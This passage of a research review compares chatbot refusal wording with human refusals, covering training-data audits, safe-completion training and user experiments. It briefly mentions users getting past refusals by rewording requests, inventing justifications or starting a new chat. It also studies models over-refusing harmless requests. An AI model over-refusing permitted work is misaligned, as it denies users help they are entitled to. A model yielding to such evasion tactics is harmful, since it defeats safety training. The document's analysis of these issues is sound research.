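Typed refusals have two possible equivalents of Sam's hesitation: the time before the reply appears, and the words that come before the refusal marker.

*Dispreferred responses when texting* showed that response time works as a signal between people. A person who wants to accept an invitation can usually do so at once, so the sender may take a delay as a sign of reluctance.

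A chatbot's response time depends on how busy the company's computers are, how long the conversation is, and which mode the user has chosen. Reasoning mode generally makes users wait longer, but for the four models that Li and colleagues tested with and without it, the share of requests refused differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. A longer wait caused by reasoning mode is therefore almost no indication of whether the chatbot will refuse.

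A refusal may even finish sooner than a yes. GPT-4o's standard refusal is eight words long, while an answer might run to several paragraphs. A user also can't easily add to a request while waiting. Dana can say "It's not till the afternoon" during Sam's silence, but a chatbot user would normally have to stop the reply and send a new message.

The position of the refusal marker is a better measure because it is part of the message and anyone can count the words before it. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) examined how 8,512 refusals from seven freely downloadable models began. More than nine in ten opened with a phrase from a list of known refusal openings. One of the models, Qwen2.5, gave 91 refusals to harmful requests from one test set, and 87 of them began with "I'm sorry, but I".

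When a model starts almost every refusal with "I'm sorry, but", a user who has seen the phrase a few times can recognize a refusal by the second word. In speech those words might delay a no, but here they make it as clear as the refusal marker that follows. Counting the words before "can't" would therefore overstate how much an apologetic model delays. The count would also fall when the model dropped the apology, even though the user learned the answer at about the same point.

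About 5% of the refusals that Howard and colleagues examined opened instead with an objection to the request, an acknowledgement, or a disclaimer such as "I understand you're looking for". That is close to the 3% with explanatory prefaces in the other study, but the two groups don't match exactly because some of the replies in the 5% never explicitly refused.

Only 31 of the 8,512 opened as if the model would help and then declined. A typical one offers to help with creative writing, "but I cannot generate fake reviews". People often refuse in a similar way, with a "yes, but". The models usually declined straight after the offer, before supplying anything the user had asked for. The typical delay was 22 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time.

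A long preface puts the reason first and can prepare the user for a refusal. But the user can skip to the end of the message, and has no chance to withdraw the request before it is refused, which Madge was able to do.

### How the refusals compare with people's

The table compares the models' refusals with figures from the studies of phone calls, a campus survey and everyday favours.

| Part of the refusal | People | Models |
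|---|---|---|
| Delay or preface | 65% of rejections on the phone began with a breath, "well" or "um" | About 3% began with an explanation specific to the request |
| Hedge | Common, as in "I don't think I can" | None |
| Apology | Common, but optional | 0% to 94%, depending on the model |
| Refusal marker | 9 of 42 people refusing a survey gave an assertive "no" | 90% refused explicitly |
| Account | 67 of 90 refusals of small favours included a reason | 77% included a reason |
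| Alternative offer | Optional | 55% offered something else and 39% provided it |

Refusal markers were counted differently for the models and for people in the campus survey. "I can't" was enough to make a model's refusal explicit, but the survey classed it as an account. The contrast still holds, because people often add "I don't think" to "I can't", and the models never did.

Some human refusals look more like the models'. Kendrick and Torreira describe a call in which Mark asks Nan whether she wants to go to a carnival. She says "Oh no" almost at once, then pauses for 0.3 seconds and adds that she is too tired. She refuses first and gives her reason afterwards, as the newer models usually do. But only a quarter of the rejections in those phone calls were flat, and Nan was declining an offer from Mark, not a request for a favour.

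People and models give reasons for refusing about equally often, but their reasons are nearly opposite. People mostly say that they can't, whereas the models gave inability as the main reason in only 19 of their 2,461 refusals and said in some way that the request was wrong in 1,727. Models come closer to the human pattern when they cite their rules, because they are then blaming something outside the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most often, in 21% of its refusals.

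An ethical objection often depends on what the user means to do, which the user can describe however they like. Sam can't change the fact that Dana has no car to lend, but someone who wants a threatening letter can say that it's for a novel. The claim may be true, and the assistant usually can't check. Some people give this kind of justification before anyone has refused. In one of the coding examples, a user asks for an insult and adds that they need it for a book.

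Most of the models' refusals were clear, but many were negotiable because they gave reasons the user could argue with. The original worry about hesitant and hedged refusals therefore mostly doesn't apply to these models, but the worry about giving reasons does. Offering an alternative could also lead to more bargaining, or it could satisfy the user and end it.

Ten percent of refusals were implicit, but the share was 22% to 34% for the Qwen models and 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some implicit refusals contain no refusal marker. In one example, a user asks an earlier Gemini model for a toxic remark to make while bragging. The model replies that this is a very good question, then advises against bragging. The user may reasonably conclude that the model misunderstood, and ask again.

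### Requests that people might refuse firmly too

A serious weakness of the comparison with people is that those in the phone calls were turning down things like coffee and visits, while the models were refusing to help with crimes, hate and self-harm. If Dana had asked Sam to help her break into an ex-boyfriend's email, Sam might also have skipped "I'd love to, but", refused at once, and told her it was wrong. Some of the difference between people and models may therefore come from what each was refusing. A fairer comparison would use recordings of people refusing similar requests, but those would be hard to collect.

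The models' refusals varied with the request. Those about suicide and self-harm had the most apologies and expressions of care, but about 40% still criticised the request. Li and colleagues consider this a problem because people considering suicide or self-harm may already feel ashamed. The models refused most explicitly when the request was about sexual or violent crimes, and in those cases they were also least likely to provide any other help.

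Assistants also turn down many requests that aren't harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusals from replies to requests that exceed the model's abilities, leave out necessary information, or only look dangerous. When the researchers made models refuse by altering the models' internal activity, the style of refusal depended on which kind of request the alteration was derived from. Some refusals cited policy, others asked for missing context, and others gently changed the subject.

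Refusals of harmless requests could therefore look more like Sam's. A model that can't open a file faces a practical obstacle that the user can remove by pasting in the text. A model that asks for missing details is inviting another attempt. In a sample of everyday requests, the 1% figure for inability would probably be much higher, and the number of refusals that users can do something about might be too.

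Nobody answered the models' replies, so Li and colleagues can't show whether a user would argue with the reason, accept the offer or end the conversation.

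## Refusals in training data: what models are taught to say

Apologies have nearly disappeared from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals, which shows how quickly the wording can change. After a language model has learned from human writing, companies turn it into an assistant with further training, called *post-training*. Refusal wording can enter a model at this stage through example replies, votes and written rules.

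To train a model on example replies, a company collects requests paired with suitable answers, written by people or by another model, and adjusts the model until it produces similar answers. If most refusals in the examples open with "I'm sorry, but", the model's refusals will probably open that way too.

A *preference vote* is a judgement that one reply to a request is better than another. (It is unrelated to the "preferred response" of conversation analysis.) Training on votes makes a model more likely to produce the kind of reply that wins. A vote applies to the whole reply, so a model could learn to apologise from replies that won because of their useful advice.

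Companies can also write rules and have an AI model grade replies against them. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which the grader checks whether simple statements about a reply are true, such as that it contains threatening language. The method combines the results into a score that the model being trained learns to raise. A rule can reward a refusal for giving a reason without specifying its wording.

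### An audit of public datasets

Because companies publish little of their post-training data, von Recum and colleagues searched public datasets and made the first large audit of the refusals in them. They collected 8,650 refusals, most of them from records of real chats. Of the 8,422 whose sources they list, 4,894 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Li and colleagues also used, and 884 from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared.

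Over two-thirds of these refusals were therefore taken from a chatbot's replies to users rather than written as good examples. Training a new model on old chats may pass on the old chatbot's wording, which could help explain why models from different companies have used such similar phrases. Some developers instead remove refusals from their public datasets because they want a model that doesn't refuse.

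The audit can't show how common refusals are in training data. The researchers started with a few refusals and repeatedly searched for similar text, so they may have missed unusual ones.

They sorted the refusals by the reason for refusing. *Should not* refusals involve a prohibition, for example on breaking the law or revealing private information. *Cannot* refusals involve an inability, such as being unable to draw or not knowing about recent events. The audit has 16 labels, of which six are for prohibitions and eight for inabilities. (The other two are for replies that aren't refusals and for permitted tasks such as translating a user's text.)

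Some *cannot* refusals include a way to remove the obstacle or an alternative to the request. In one of the audit's examples, a user asks for the nearest restaurant, and the model replies that it needs a city or zip code. In another, a model that can't draw a cat offers to describe one.

Refusals based on inability are common in everyday use. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used an automatic classifier to sort almost 100,000 replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. The classifier found 3,202 refusals based on technical limits or missing information and 2,655 based on ethical concerns. Inability accounted for 55% of these refusals, a far larger share than in Li and colleagues' study, which used only harmful requests.

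The audit's labels don't always match what the model told the user, because many refusals in the datasets gave no explicit reason and the annotators had to infer one. In one example, a user asks for tips on shoplifting and the model replies only "I can't help with that." The label is legal compliance, because the request makes the likely reason obvious.

Four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals, and all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this partly to vague replies, but they had also picked unusual refusals to test their categories, which may have lowered agreement. Still, if annotators with a written list of reasons can't agree on why a model refused, a user may not know what to change in their request.

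The audit also left out much of the refusals' wording. The researchers noticed that many replies appealed to ethics but dropped this as a category because it overlapped with the others. They didn't count apologies, hedges or offers of alternatives.

The researchers did vary the phrasing in a separate set of artificial refusals. An AI model wrote 104,000 requests and refusals, and further rewording produced about 7 million pairs. Some refusals became shorter, longer or more empathetic. Others became "soft" refusals, which avoided an overt "no" and offered an alternative. But the researchers wanted to train a classifier to recognise the reason for a refusal whatever its wording, so they didn't test how people would respond to each version.

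### Separating the refusal from the reason

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that 1,922 of the 2,163 replies (89%) in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a widely used set of safety examples, opened with a refusal marker and then explained the refusal. A model trained on these examples would learn to refuse plainly first and then give its reason, as most of the newer models in Li and colleagues' study do.

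Kim and Kim tested whether the refusal marker makes models refuse harmless requests, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. They took 256 of the safety examples and had an AI model rewrite each reply in several ways, including one with only the marker, one with only the reason, and one with both. They then trained four small models on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary questions and answers, and tested them on harmless requests that look dangerous. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model answered properly.

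| Model | Marker only | Marker, then reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 40 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 52 | 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 48 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 47 | 71 |

All four models made far fewer mistakes when their training examples left out the refusal marker. Most of this improvement remained when the reason was cut to a single sentence, so the length of the examples doesn't explain it.

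Leaving out the marker made models at most slightly less safe. In two tests of harmful requests, models trained only on reasons complied with 0% to 6% of requests, compared with 0% to 3% for models trained on both the marker and the reasons. When GPT-5.1 graded the replies instead of the original AI judge, the compliance rates for the two kinds of training never differed by more than three percentage points.

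To find out why the marker caused mistakes, Kim and Kim changed the opening of the examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Opening of the training examples | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| The original refusal markers, then the reason | 40% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 45% |
| One of 15 different refusal markers, then the reason | 55% |
| The reason only | 65% |

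The phrase "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as the original markers, even though it isn't a refusal. This suggests that much of the problem comes from repetition. If every reply to an alarming request starts the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening whenever a request contains a word like "kill", regardless of what the user wants.

The 15 markers ranged from formal and concise to empathetic, and using them reversed more than half of the decline. But all 15 were in the same training set, so the test can't show whether an empathetic refusal works better than a formal one.

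Another experiment gives weaker evidence that models link the marker to particular words. Kim and Kim added it only to examples containing a chosen word, such as "money" or "shoot". When the word was "money", the share of harmless money questions that the model answered fell from 60% to 36%. But it also fell to 42% when they chose any of the other four words, so most of the drop didn't depend on choosing "money". The result for "shoot" is more convincing, because the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word when the marker was tied to it and 88% to 90% otherwise.

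The content of the reason mattered as well. Some training examples gave a specific reason, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while others referred only to "this kind of behavior". Llama-3.1-8B answered 75% of the harmless requests after training on specific reasons and 63% after training on generic ones. A specific reason also tells the user more about the objection, which could help them correct a mistake or argue.

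Training on reasons alone could reduce repeated requests, because fewer users would be refused by mistake. It could also increase them, because the remaining refusals would often have no refusal marker. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained this way replied that it was highly illegal and dangerous, and recommended getting professional help with any problems in the home. Most people would recognise that as a refusal, but if the request were less extreme, a user might take the same kind of reply for a warning and ask for the actual answer.

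### Do votes reward a detailed refusal?

On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The votes therefore show how people judge refusals of their own requests. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these comparisons.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Refusal for a technical reason | 16% | 46% | 39% |
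| Refusal for an ethical reason | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Training a model on these votes alone would mainly teach it not to refuse, so a company would also need examples or rules to keep the refusals it wanted.

The gap between ethical and technical refusals may have to do with face, since a technical refusal such as "I can't access live prices" doesn't criticise the person asking. But the two kinds of refusal also answered different requests. Some ethical refusals were probably mistakes, as 70% of them answered requests that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful. Ethical refusals of these unflagged requests won 7% of their comparisons, against 11% for those of flagged requests.

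Longer ethical refusals won more often, by about nine percentage points for each standard deviation of length. Those closer in meaning to the request also won more often, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Pasch concludes that users prefer refusals that offer context, reasons or alternatives over stock phrases.

That may be true, but length is a crude measure of detail. Voters on the site like longer replies in general. Across all replies, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a gain of about eight points, nearly the same as for ethical refusals. So voters may favor a long refusal just for its length. A long refusal could also consist of moral advice, and one that merely repeats the user's words would count as close to the request without explaining anything.

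For technical refusals, length made no clear difference. If the model can't access today's gold price, for example, a longer explanation of why may not help much.

### Training a model to decline and redirect

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training research that aims to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI used its version, *safe-completion training*, for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the method in detail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

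OpenAI previously trained models either to comply or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend, so the wording of a request mattered a great deal. In one example, a user asks for the electrical details needed to set off a firework material from a distance. An earlier model, o3, fully answered a neutral, technical version of the request. When the request began with "Tell me how to light" but asked for the same details, o3 apologised and said only that it couldn't help. Someone who received that refusal might have got the answer by rewording the request.

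Safe-completion training focuses more on the content of the reply. In the first stage, OpenAI gives a model the safety policy with each request and tells it to choose between a full answer, general information that stays within the policy, and a refusal. If the model refuses, it should be courteous, give "a brief rationale" and suggest alternatives. OpenAI removes unsafe replies and uses the rest as training examples, without the policy attached, so that the new model learns to follow the policy without being shown it.

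In one of these examples, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in a bag. The reply refuses, mentions "the obvious ethical issues", warns that shoplifting is against the law and suggests saving up for the earbuds. Examples like this could be one source of the moral language that Li and colleagues found. The user can't change the reasons given for the refusal, and saving up won't appeal to someone who wanted the earbuds for free.

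In the second stage, the model produces its own replies, and AI graders give each one two scores between 0 and 1. One is for safety, *s*, and the other for helpfulness, *h*. The reward is the two multiplied together:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering relevant alternatives. In an invented example, a dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with a reason and a useful alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to add reasons and alternatives when it can't safely comply.

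GPT-5's reply to the request about fireworks has this form. It declines to give the details because they could enable harm, then gives advice for someone working on "a permitted, professional display" and offers to write a checklist of questions for suppliers. The user could accept the offer, or could reply that they do have a permit, a justification that they hadn't given but that the refusal suggests.

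That justification might not help them much, since the training penalises unsafe details even when the user's purpose is unclear. Safe-completion training may therefore give people more to say after a refusal while making it harder to succeed by rewording the request. Intent still matters when a user says they want to blow up a building, because OpenAI's policy then requires the model to refuse even general information that it could otherwise provide, although the user could start a new chat and leave that out.

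Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On requests with harmful intent, safe-completion training raised the average helpfulness of safe replies by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from how the scale is defined, because a bare refusal always gets the lowest score and a refusal with useful alternatives can get a three.

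In a more independent test, human reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 requests without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other reply more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They rated about 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87% of the others. But some requests were harmless or ambiguous, so the reviewers may have been rewarding fuller answers as well as better refusals.

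The method is consistent with the change in OpenAI's models, as GPT-5 gave far fewer bare refusals than GPT-4o. Anthropic's models may have changed for a similar reason. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes a preference for replies that follow the company's policy and are more helpful. In Li and colleagues' study, that model hardly ever refused without giving a reason.

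Both companies have also written general principles for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said the spec was meant to cover all the reasons for refusing a request and that the models' default style was warm and empathetic. That leaves the wording of a refusal open, because a model could show warmth by apologising or by offering other help.

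Anthropic's first *constitution*, from 2022, was a list of principles that an AI model used to judge replies. Von Recum and colleagues point out that the instructions for judging used broad words such as "toxic" and "harmful" and relied on the model to decide what those words covered. They also note that Anthropic published only a handful of the resulting judgements, which makes it hard to trace a phrase in a refusal to a particular principle.

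### What the user says next

There is good evidence that some training encourages models to give reasons for refusing and to offer alternatives, but little sign that it encourages hedging or hesitation. Reasons and offers could both lead users to ask again, but most training records stop at the refusal, so they can't show whether this happens.

Each record in the audit consists of any instructions from the developer, the conversation so far and the model's reply. The researchers labelled only the final reply. In one of their examples, a user who asked for the mayor's phone number and received the office number says that they meant her personal one, and the model refuses. This user was following up an answer, but the conversation in a record could also include an earlier refusal and the user's response to it, such as a re-request.

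The graders in safe-completion training also see nothing after the model's reply, so a refusal earns the same reward whether the user would have accepted it or argued for another ten messages. Preference votes have a similar limit, because someone who votes for a detailed refusal may be satisfied with the explanation or may have noticed a way to get around it.

Some training data does include what people say after a refusal. Von Recum and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which Anthropic had people choose the better of two replies at each turn of a conversation, so a person who chose a refusal could then respond to it. But people doing this as a task may keep pushing when an ordinary user would give up.

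The chat collections are more promising, because they record what users typed for their own purposes. Chatbot Arena also has conversations that continue past the first reply. Pasch left out more than 7,500 of them so that each vote would reflect a single reply, since later turns might contain users' clarifications or attempts to get round the model's safety training. A study of re-requests would need those kinds of turns.

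## Experiments with users: explained, redirected and bare refusals

Since 2024, at least three experiments have compared how people react to differently worded refusals from AI assistants. People generally rated explained refusals better than bare ones, though an explanation helped much less when refusals were frequent. All three experiments mainly measured how people rate a refusal, and the two later ones gave participants no way to reply to it. They don't establish whether an explanation leads people to drop the request or to argue.

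### Four styles of denial

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from a stock opening of chatbot refusals at the time. In one of its two studies, the model lacked the technical ability to do what the user wanted, and in the other, a policy restricted what it could do.

Both studies compared a baseline refusal, which was a brief denial with no reason, to factual, opinionated and diverting refusals. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) later used the same three labels in a study where a chatbot was told to refuse ordinary requests from 22 creative writers. The chatbot's instructions give an idea of what each style involves. A factual refusal explained that an AI lacks the abilities the task needs, an opinionated one told the writer that it was inappropriate to ask an AI for this, and a diverting one suggested three things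 to do instead.

Participants in the 2024 studies found the brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. The finding about brief denials matters less now because newer models seldom refuse without a reason. For those models, it would be more useful to know which reasons and alternatives work best, and for what.

### Five answers to the same question

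In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States try four chatbots. With each chatbot, participants picked two topics from a list of five and saw a prepared question on each topic, along with a motive to imagine. One question asked for classic jokes, with either a harmless motive (compiling a coffee-table book) or a harmful one (finding jokes to use against particular groups).

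One of the two questions got a full answer, and the other got one of four kinds of refusal. Each participant saw every kind of refusal once. GPT-4o, an AI model, had written all the replies beforehand. Participants answered ten questions about each reply on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below are sums of the published regression coefficients.

| Reply | What it does | Satisfaction | Frustration | Likely to keep using the chatbot |
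|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives complete, specific information | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | Discusses the topic vaguely, without admitting that it is holding anything back | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers information on something related | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that." | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

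Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by about 0.8 points compared with a direct refusal, but satisfaction was still 2.7 points lower than for a full answer. The explanation raised the chatbot's perceived transparency more, by 1.5 points, so people apparently felt they understood the decision better.

Redirection did no better than an explanation, which is surprising because diverting replies were well received in 2024. The reason may be that the questions all looked harmless. Some were about how vaccines work or the benefits of a balanced diet, and someone who wants to know how vaccines work has little use for a related, safer topic. These ratings are therefore better evidence about mistaken refusals than about refusals of dangerous requests.

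In Zheng and colleagues' study, people with a harmless motive were 0.6 to 0.7 points less satisfied than people with a harmful one after direct and explained refusals, and about equally satisfied after partial compliance. These differences come from adding up the study's coefficients. Zheng and colleagues write the opposite, that people with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals. Their analysis had separate terms for the motive and for whether the chatbot had made the right decision. Since refusing a harmful motive was always right and refusing a harmless one was always wrong, the two terms have to be added together to compare the groups after a refusal.

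The combined result is also more plausible, because someone who wants jokes for a coffee-table book has more reason to be annoyed by a refusal and has a good justification to offer if the chatbot gives them the chance.

Participants liked partial compliance far more than any other kind of refusal, but it is also the kind most likely to mislead, since it includes no statement that the chatbot is refusing. One example given to GPT-4o contained only the statement that "these processes typically involve several chemical reactions" at various temperatures. When participants rated how far the chatbot had complied, partial replies scored only 1.3 points below full answers, compared with 4.2 points below for direct refusals, so many people may not have noticed that the chatbot was refusing.

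In real use, such a reply would probably draw a follow-up question. A user who reads a vague paragraph about chemical reactions may well ask which chemicals and what temperatures, without feeling that they are challenging a refusal. The type of refusal that people liked best could therefore lead to the most repeat requests. OpenAI's safe-completion example about fireworks partly avoids this because the model openly declines first.

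### Refusals that come too often

Zheng's participants saw each kind of refusal only once. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied repeated refusals. They had 599 people in the United States read 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, and click an arrow to see an AI's reply appear as if typed live. The researchers had prepared every reply in advance. Some were true, some were deliberately false, and some were refusals.

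The experiment had five groups of about 120 participants each. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals each, and two groups saw four. In one group of each pair, the refusals were bare, as in "I'm unable to answer that question." In the other, the same sentence went on to give a reason, either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information". Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

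| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with an explained refusal | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 | 0.68 (0.47 to 0.90) |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.18 (−0.04 to 0.39) |

The explanation clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent the benefit was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The two effects differed by about half a point, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.81, which is good evidence that the explanation helped more when refusals were rare.

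It is less clear why the benefit shrank. People who saw two explained refusals read each reason once, while people who saw four read each reason twice. Those who saw four may have been tired of refusals, or they may have stopped believing reasons they had already read. An experiment with four different reasons could help separate these possibilities. Nahar and colleagues have published their data, which may also show whether the first explained refusal worked as well for people who saw four as for people who saw two.

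Bare refusals scored close to 1, the lowest possible rating, even when they were rare. The ratings had little room to fall when bare refusals were more frequent, so the experiment can't show whether people mind a fourth one more than a second.

Even the best-rated refusals scored lower than false answers, which averaged about 3.0, while true answers averaged about 3.8. Participants could partly tell true answers from false ones, rating the false ones 0.8 points less accurate, but they still preferred a doubtful answer to none. When asked about AI in general at the end, they mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.1 out of 5 on average), so people's general views are evidently a poor guide to how they rate particular replies.

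These refusals concern a lack of knowledge, so the assistant isn't accusing the user of anything, and trying again is harmless. The user could paste in an article, ask for a best guess, or ask to see the conflicting sources. But when an assistant refuses because a request is harmful, the user's main options are to deny the harmful purpose, dispute the rule or disguise the request. Explanations might still lose their effect with repetition when the content is prohibited, but this experiment didn't test that.

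Satisfaction ratings can also miss differences in what users do next. Satisfaction didn't depend on which of the two reasons participants read, but a user told "I found conflicting information" may well ask what the conflict is, whereas one told that there isn't enough information may look elsewhere.

### Satisfaction and persistence

Neither of the two later experiments recorded participants' next message or asked what they would have typed. The closest measure in Zheng's survey was how likely people were to continue using the chatbot. Nahar and colleagues asked whether people intended to use the system in future, but they averaged the answers with those to 12 other questions to get an overall evaluation. That evaluation didn't differ reliably between the five groups, although people clearly disliked the individual refusals.

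Whether people would use a chatbot in future is a separate question from whether they ask again after a refusal. Dana may say nothing more about Saturday and still gladly ask Sam for help next month, while a user who has decided never to return to a chatbot might argue with it for five more messages first. In Zheng's results, the ratings for future use and satisfaction also rose and fell almost together across the five kinds of reply, so the question about future use adds little to the satisfaction scores.

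Nahar and colleagues also asked people how far they agreed that they would "rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all". The average was 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. This question comes closer to measuring a wish to persist, but it covers AI systems in general and doesn't distinguish between pressing the same system, trying another one and using a search engine.

Frustration is similarly ambiguous. Zheng told survey participants to consider whether they felt "blocked from achieving your goal", and a blocked person might push harder. Qin and colleagues warn that refusals can cause *reactance*, a backlash against a perceived loss of control, and experiments on refusals between people linked a greater threat to face with a stronger wish to persist. But a frustrated user can also close the window, which takes less effort than writing another message.

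If explanations make people more satisfied, it may be because users no longer wonder whether the assistant misunderstood, have no need to ask why, and feel less brushed off. A participant in Qin's preliminary interviews said that a reasonable reason would make a refusal "more acceptable". If the ratings measure acceptance, users should ask again less often after better-rated refusals.

The research on obstacles suggests that explaining a refusal leads to more re-requests. A reason tells the user what to fix, supply or dispute, and users may find it satisfying for that reason. For example, "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" is more useful than a flat no to someone who has the right document. Satisfaction and re-requests would then rise together, and a designer who saw only the ratings would wrongly think that the explanation had ended the conversation.

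Both accounts fit the results of all three experiments, and preference votes don't help to choose between them either.

Zheng and Nahar also both asked for ratings straight after each reply, so they measured only the first reaction. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a refusal as an experience that begins with what users expect and continues after the message. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the respondents rated the short-term effects of example refusals at 3.5 and the long-term effects at 4.1. The long-term ratings are guesses about the future, and the examples came mainly from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Still, the respondents expected the first reaction to differ from what followed.

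Individual differences make it even harder to predict what people will do after a refusal. Nahar and colleagues measured how strongly each person wanted definite answers. Those who wanted them most rated the system that never refused 0.4 points higher overall than the systems that did. Such people might keep pressing after a refusal, or they might settle for the first answer they find elsewhere, since Nahar and colleagues also cite research in which people with this trait gathered less information before making up their minds.

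### What would have separated the two predictions

The easiest improvement would have been to add a text box under each refusal, with a button for moving on. Even asking participants "What would you type next, if anything?" would have shown whether explained refusals drew fewer replies, more justifications, or fewer people asking why. Their answers would still only be stated intentions, whereas participants using a live assistant could actually ask again.

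In a study with a live assistant, a refusal may stop someone from using the AI at all, so the researcher can't observe how they would have reacted to anything later. Qin and colleagues noticed this problem in their own study and dealt with it by combining the writers' reactions with their speculation about later stages. In a study of re-requests, leaving is one of the results, so the experimenter should record when people stop and whether they get what they wanted elsewhere.

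Participants would also need something to gain from getting an answer. Nahar's participants earned $2.94 whether or not the AI answered, and Zheng's imagined a motive that someone else had written for them, so neither group had much reason to try again. An experimenter could pay a bonus for each question that people answer correctly with the assistant's help, then have the assistant refuse to help with some of the questions.

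The most informative change would be to vary whether the user can do anything about the reason given for the refusal. The two predictions would then differ, as the table shows for a user who wants a summary of an old newspaper article.

| Refusal | If explanations settle the matter | If explanations give users something to work on |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't summarise that." | Most re-requests | Some re-requests |
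| "I can't summarise that because I don't have the text." | Few re-requests | Most re-requests |
| "I can't summarise that because no copy survives." | Few re-requests | Few re-requests |

Users might rate both explanations as similarly satisfying, so the predictions would have to be tested on what users ask next. In Zheng's experiment the direct refusals were short by design, so some of the benefit of explaining could have come from length. To test this, a further version should be as long as the explained ones but give no real reason, for example by saying that the assistant isn't in a position to summarise that particular article today.

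Counting only the first reply after the refusal would bias the comparison. Someone who gets a bare refusal may ask "Why not?" and hear the reason before trying again, while someone who got the reason at the start can try again at once. Explained refusals would then seem to cause more repeat requests, when those requests had only come two turns sooner. Experimenters should therefore follow each conversation for several messages and report questions about the reason separately from repeat requests.

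Ratings could also interfere, because a person who has just given a refusal one out of five may feel they have already complained and move on. It would be safer to collect ratings at the end, or from only half of the participants.

Such an experiment would need more people per group than either of the later two had. If 30% of users asked again after one wording and 20% after another, a study would need roughly 300 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nahar and colleagues had about 120 per group. That was plenty for comparing average ratings on a five-point scale, but a study with groups that small would often miss such a difference in how many users asked again.

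Prohibited content is harder to study this way because experimenters can't instruct participants to actually want a weapon. They could use an arbitrary rule instead, such as having the assistant refuse to reveal how any film ends while participants earn a bonus for finding out. Participants could then argue with the rule, claim an exception or reword the question without risk to others. But people who argue freely against a silly rule may fall silent when an assistant tells them that what they want is wrong.

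## What users do after a refusal in recorded chats

Public collections of chatbot conversations show what users typed after a refusal, which the experiments left out. Many users ask again, and many others leave without replying. But no published study appears to have compared what users type after differently worded refusals, so it isn't known whether explaining the refusal or offering an alternative changes the user's next message.

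### Whose chats are public

Three collections cover different users and different models.

| Collection | Conversations | Period | Where they came from | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million | April 2023 to May 2024 | A free chatbot page whose users agreed to share their chats | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | 2023 | A demonstration page and Chatbot Arena | 25 different models |
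| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | Links that users chose to make public | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude |

WildChat's users were not typical of the public. Its free page was on Hugging Face, a website for people who build AI systems, and WildChat's creators think most users had some connection with IT. Nobody needed an account, so researchers treat each internet address as one person, although a household may share an address and one person may use several. Many LMSYS-Chat-1M users came to compare models and may have been testing them.

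Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SHARECHAT* that people behave less naturally when they know researchers will see their chats. Their collection avoids this by using links that people published after the conversation. But people choose which chats to publish, and someone who gave up after a refusal has little reason to share the chat, unless the refusal was absurd enough to be funny.

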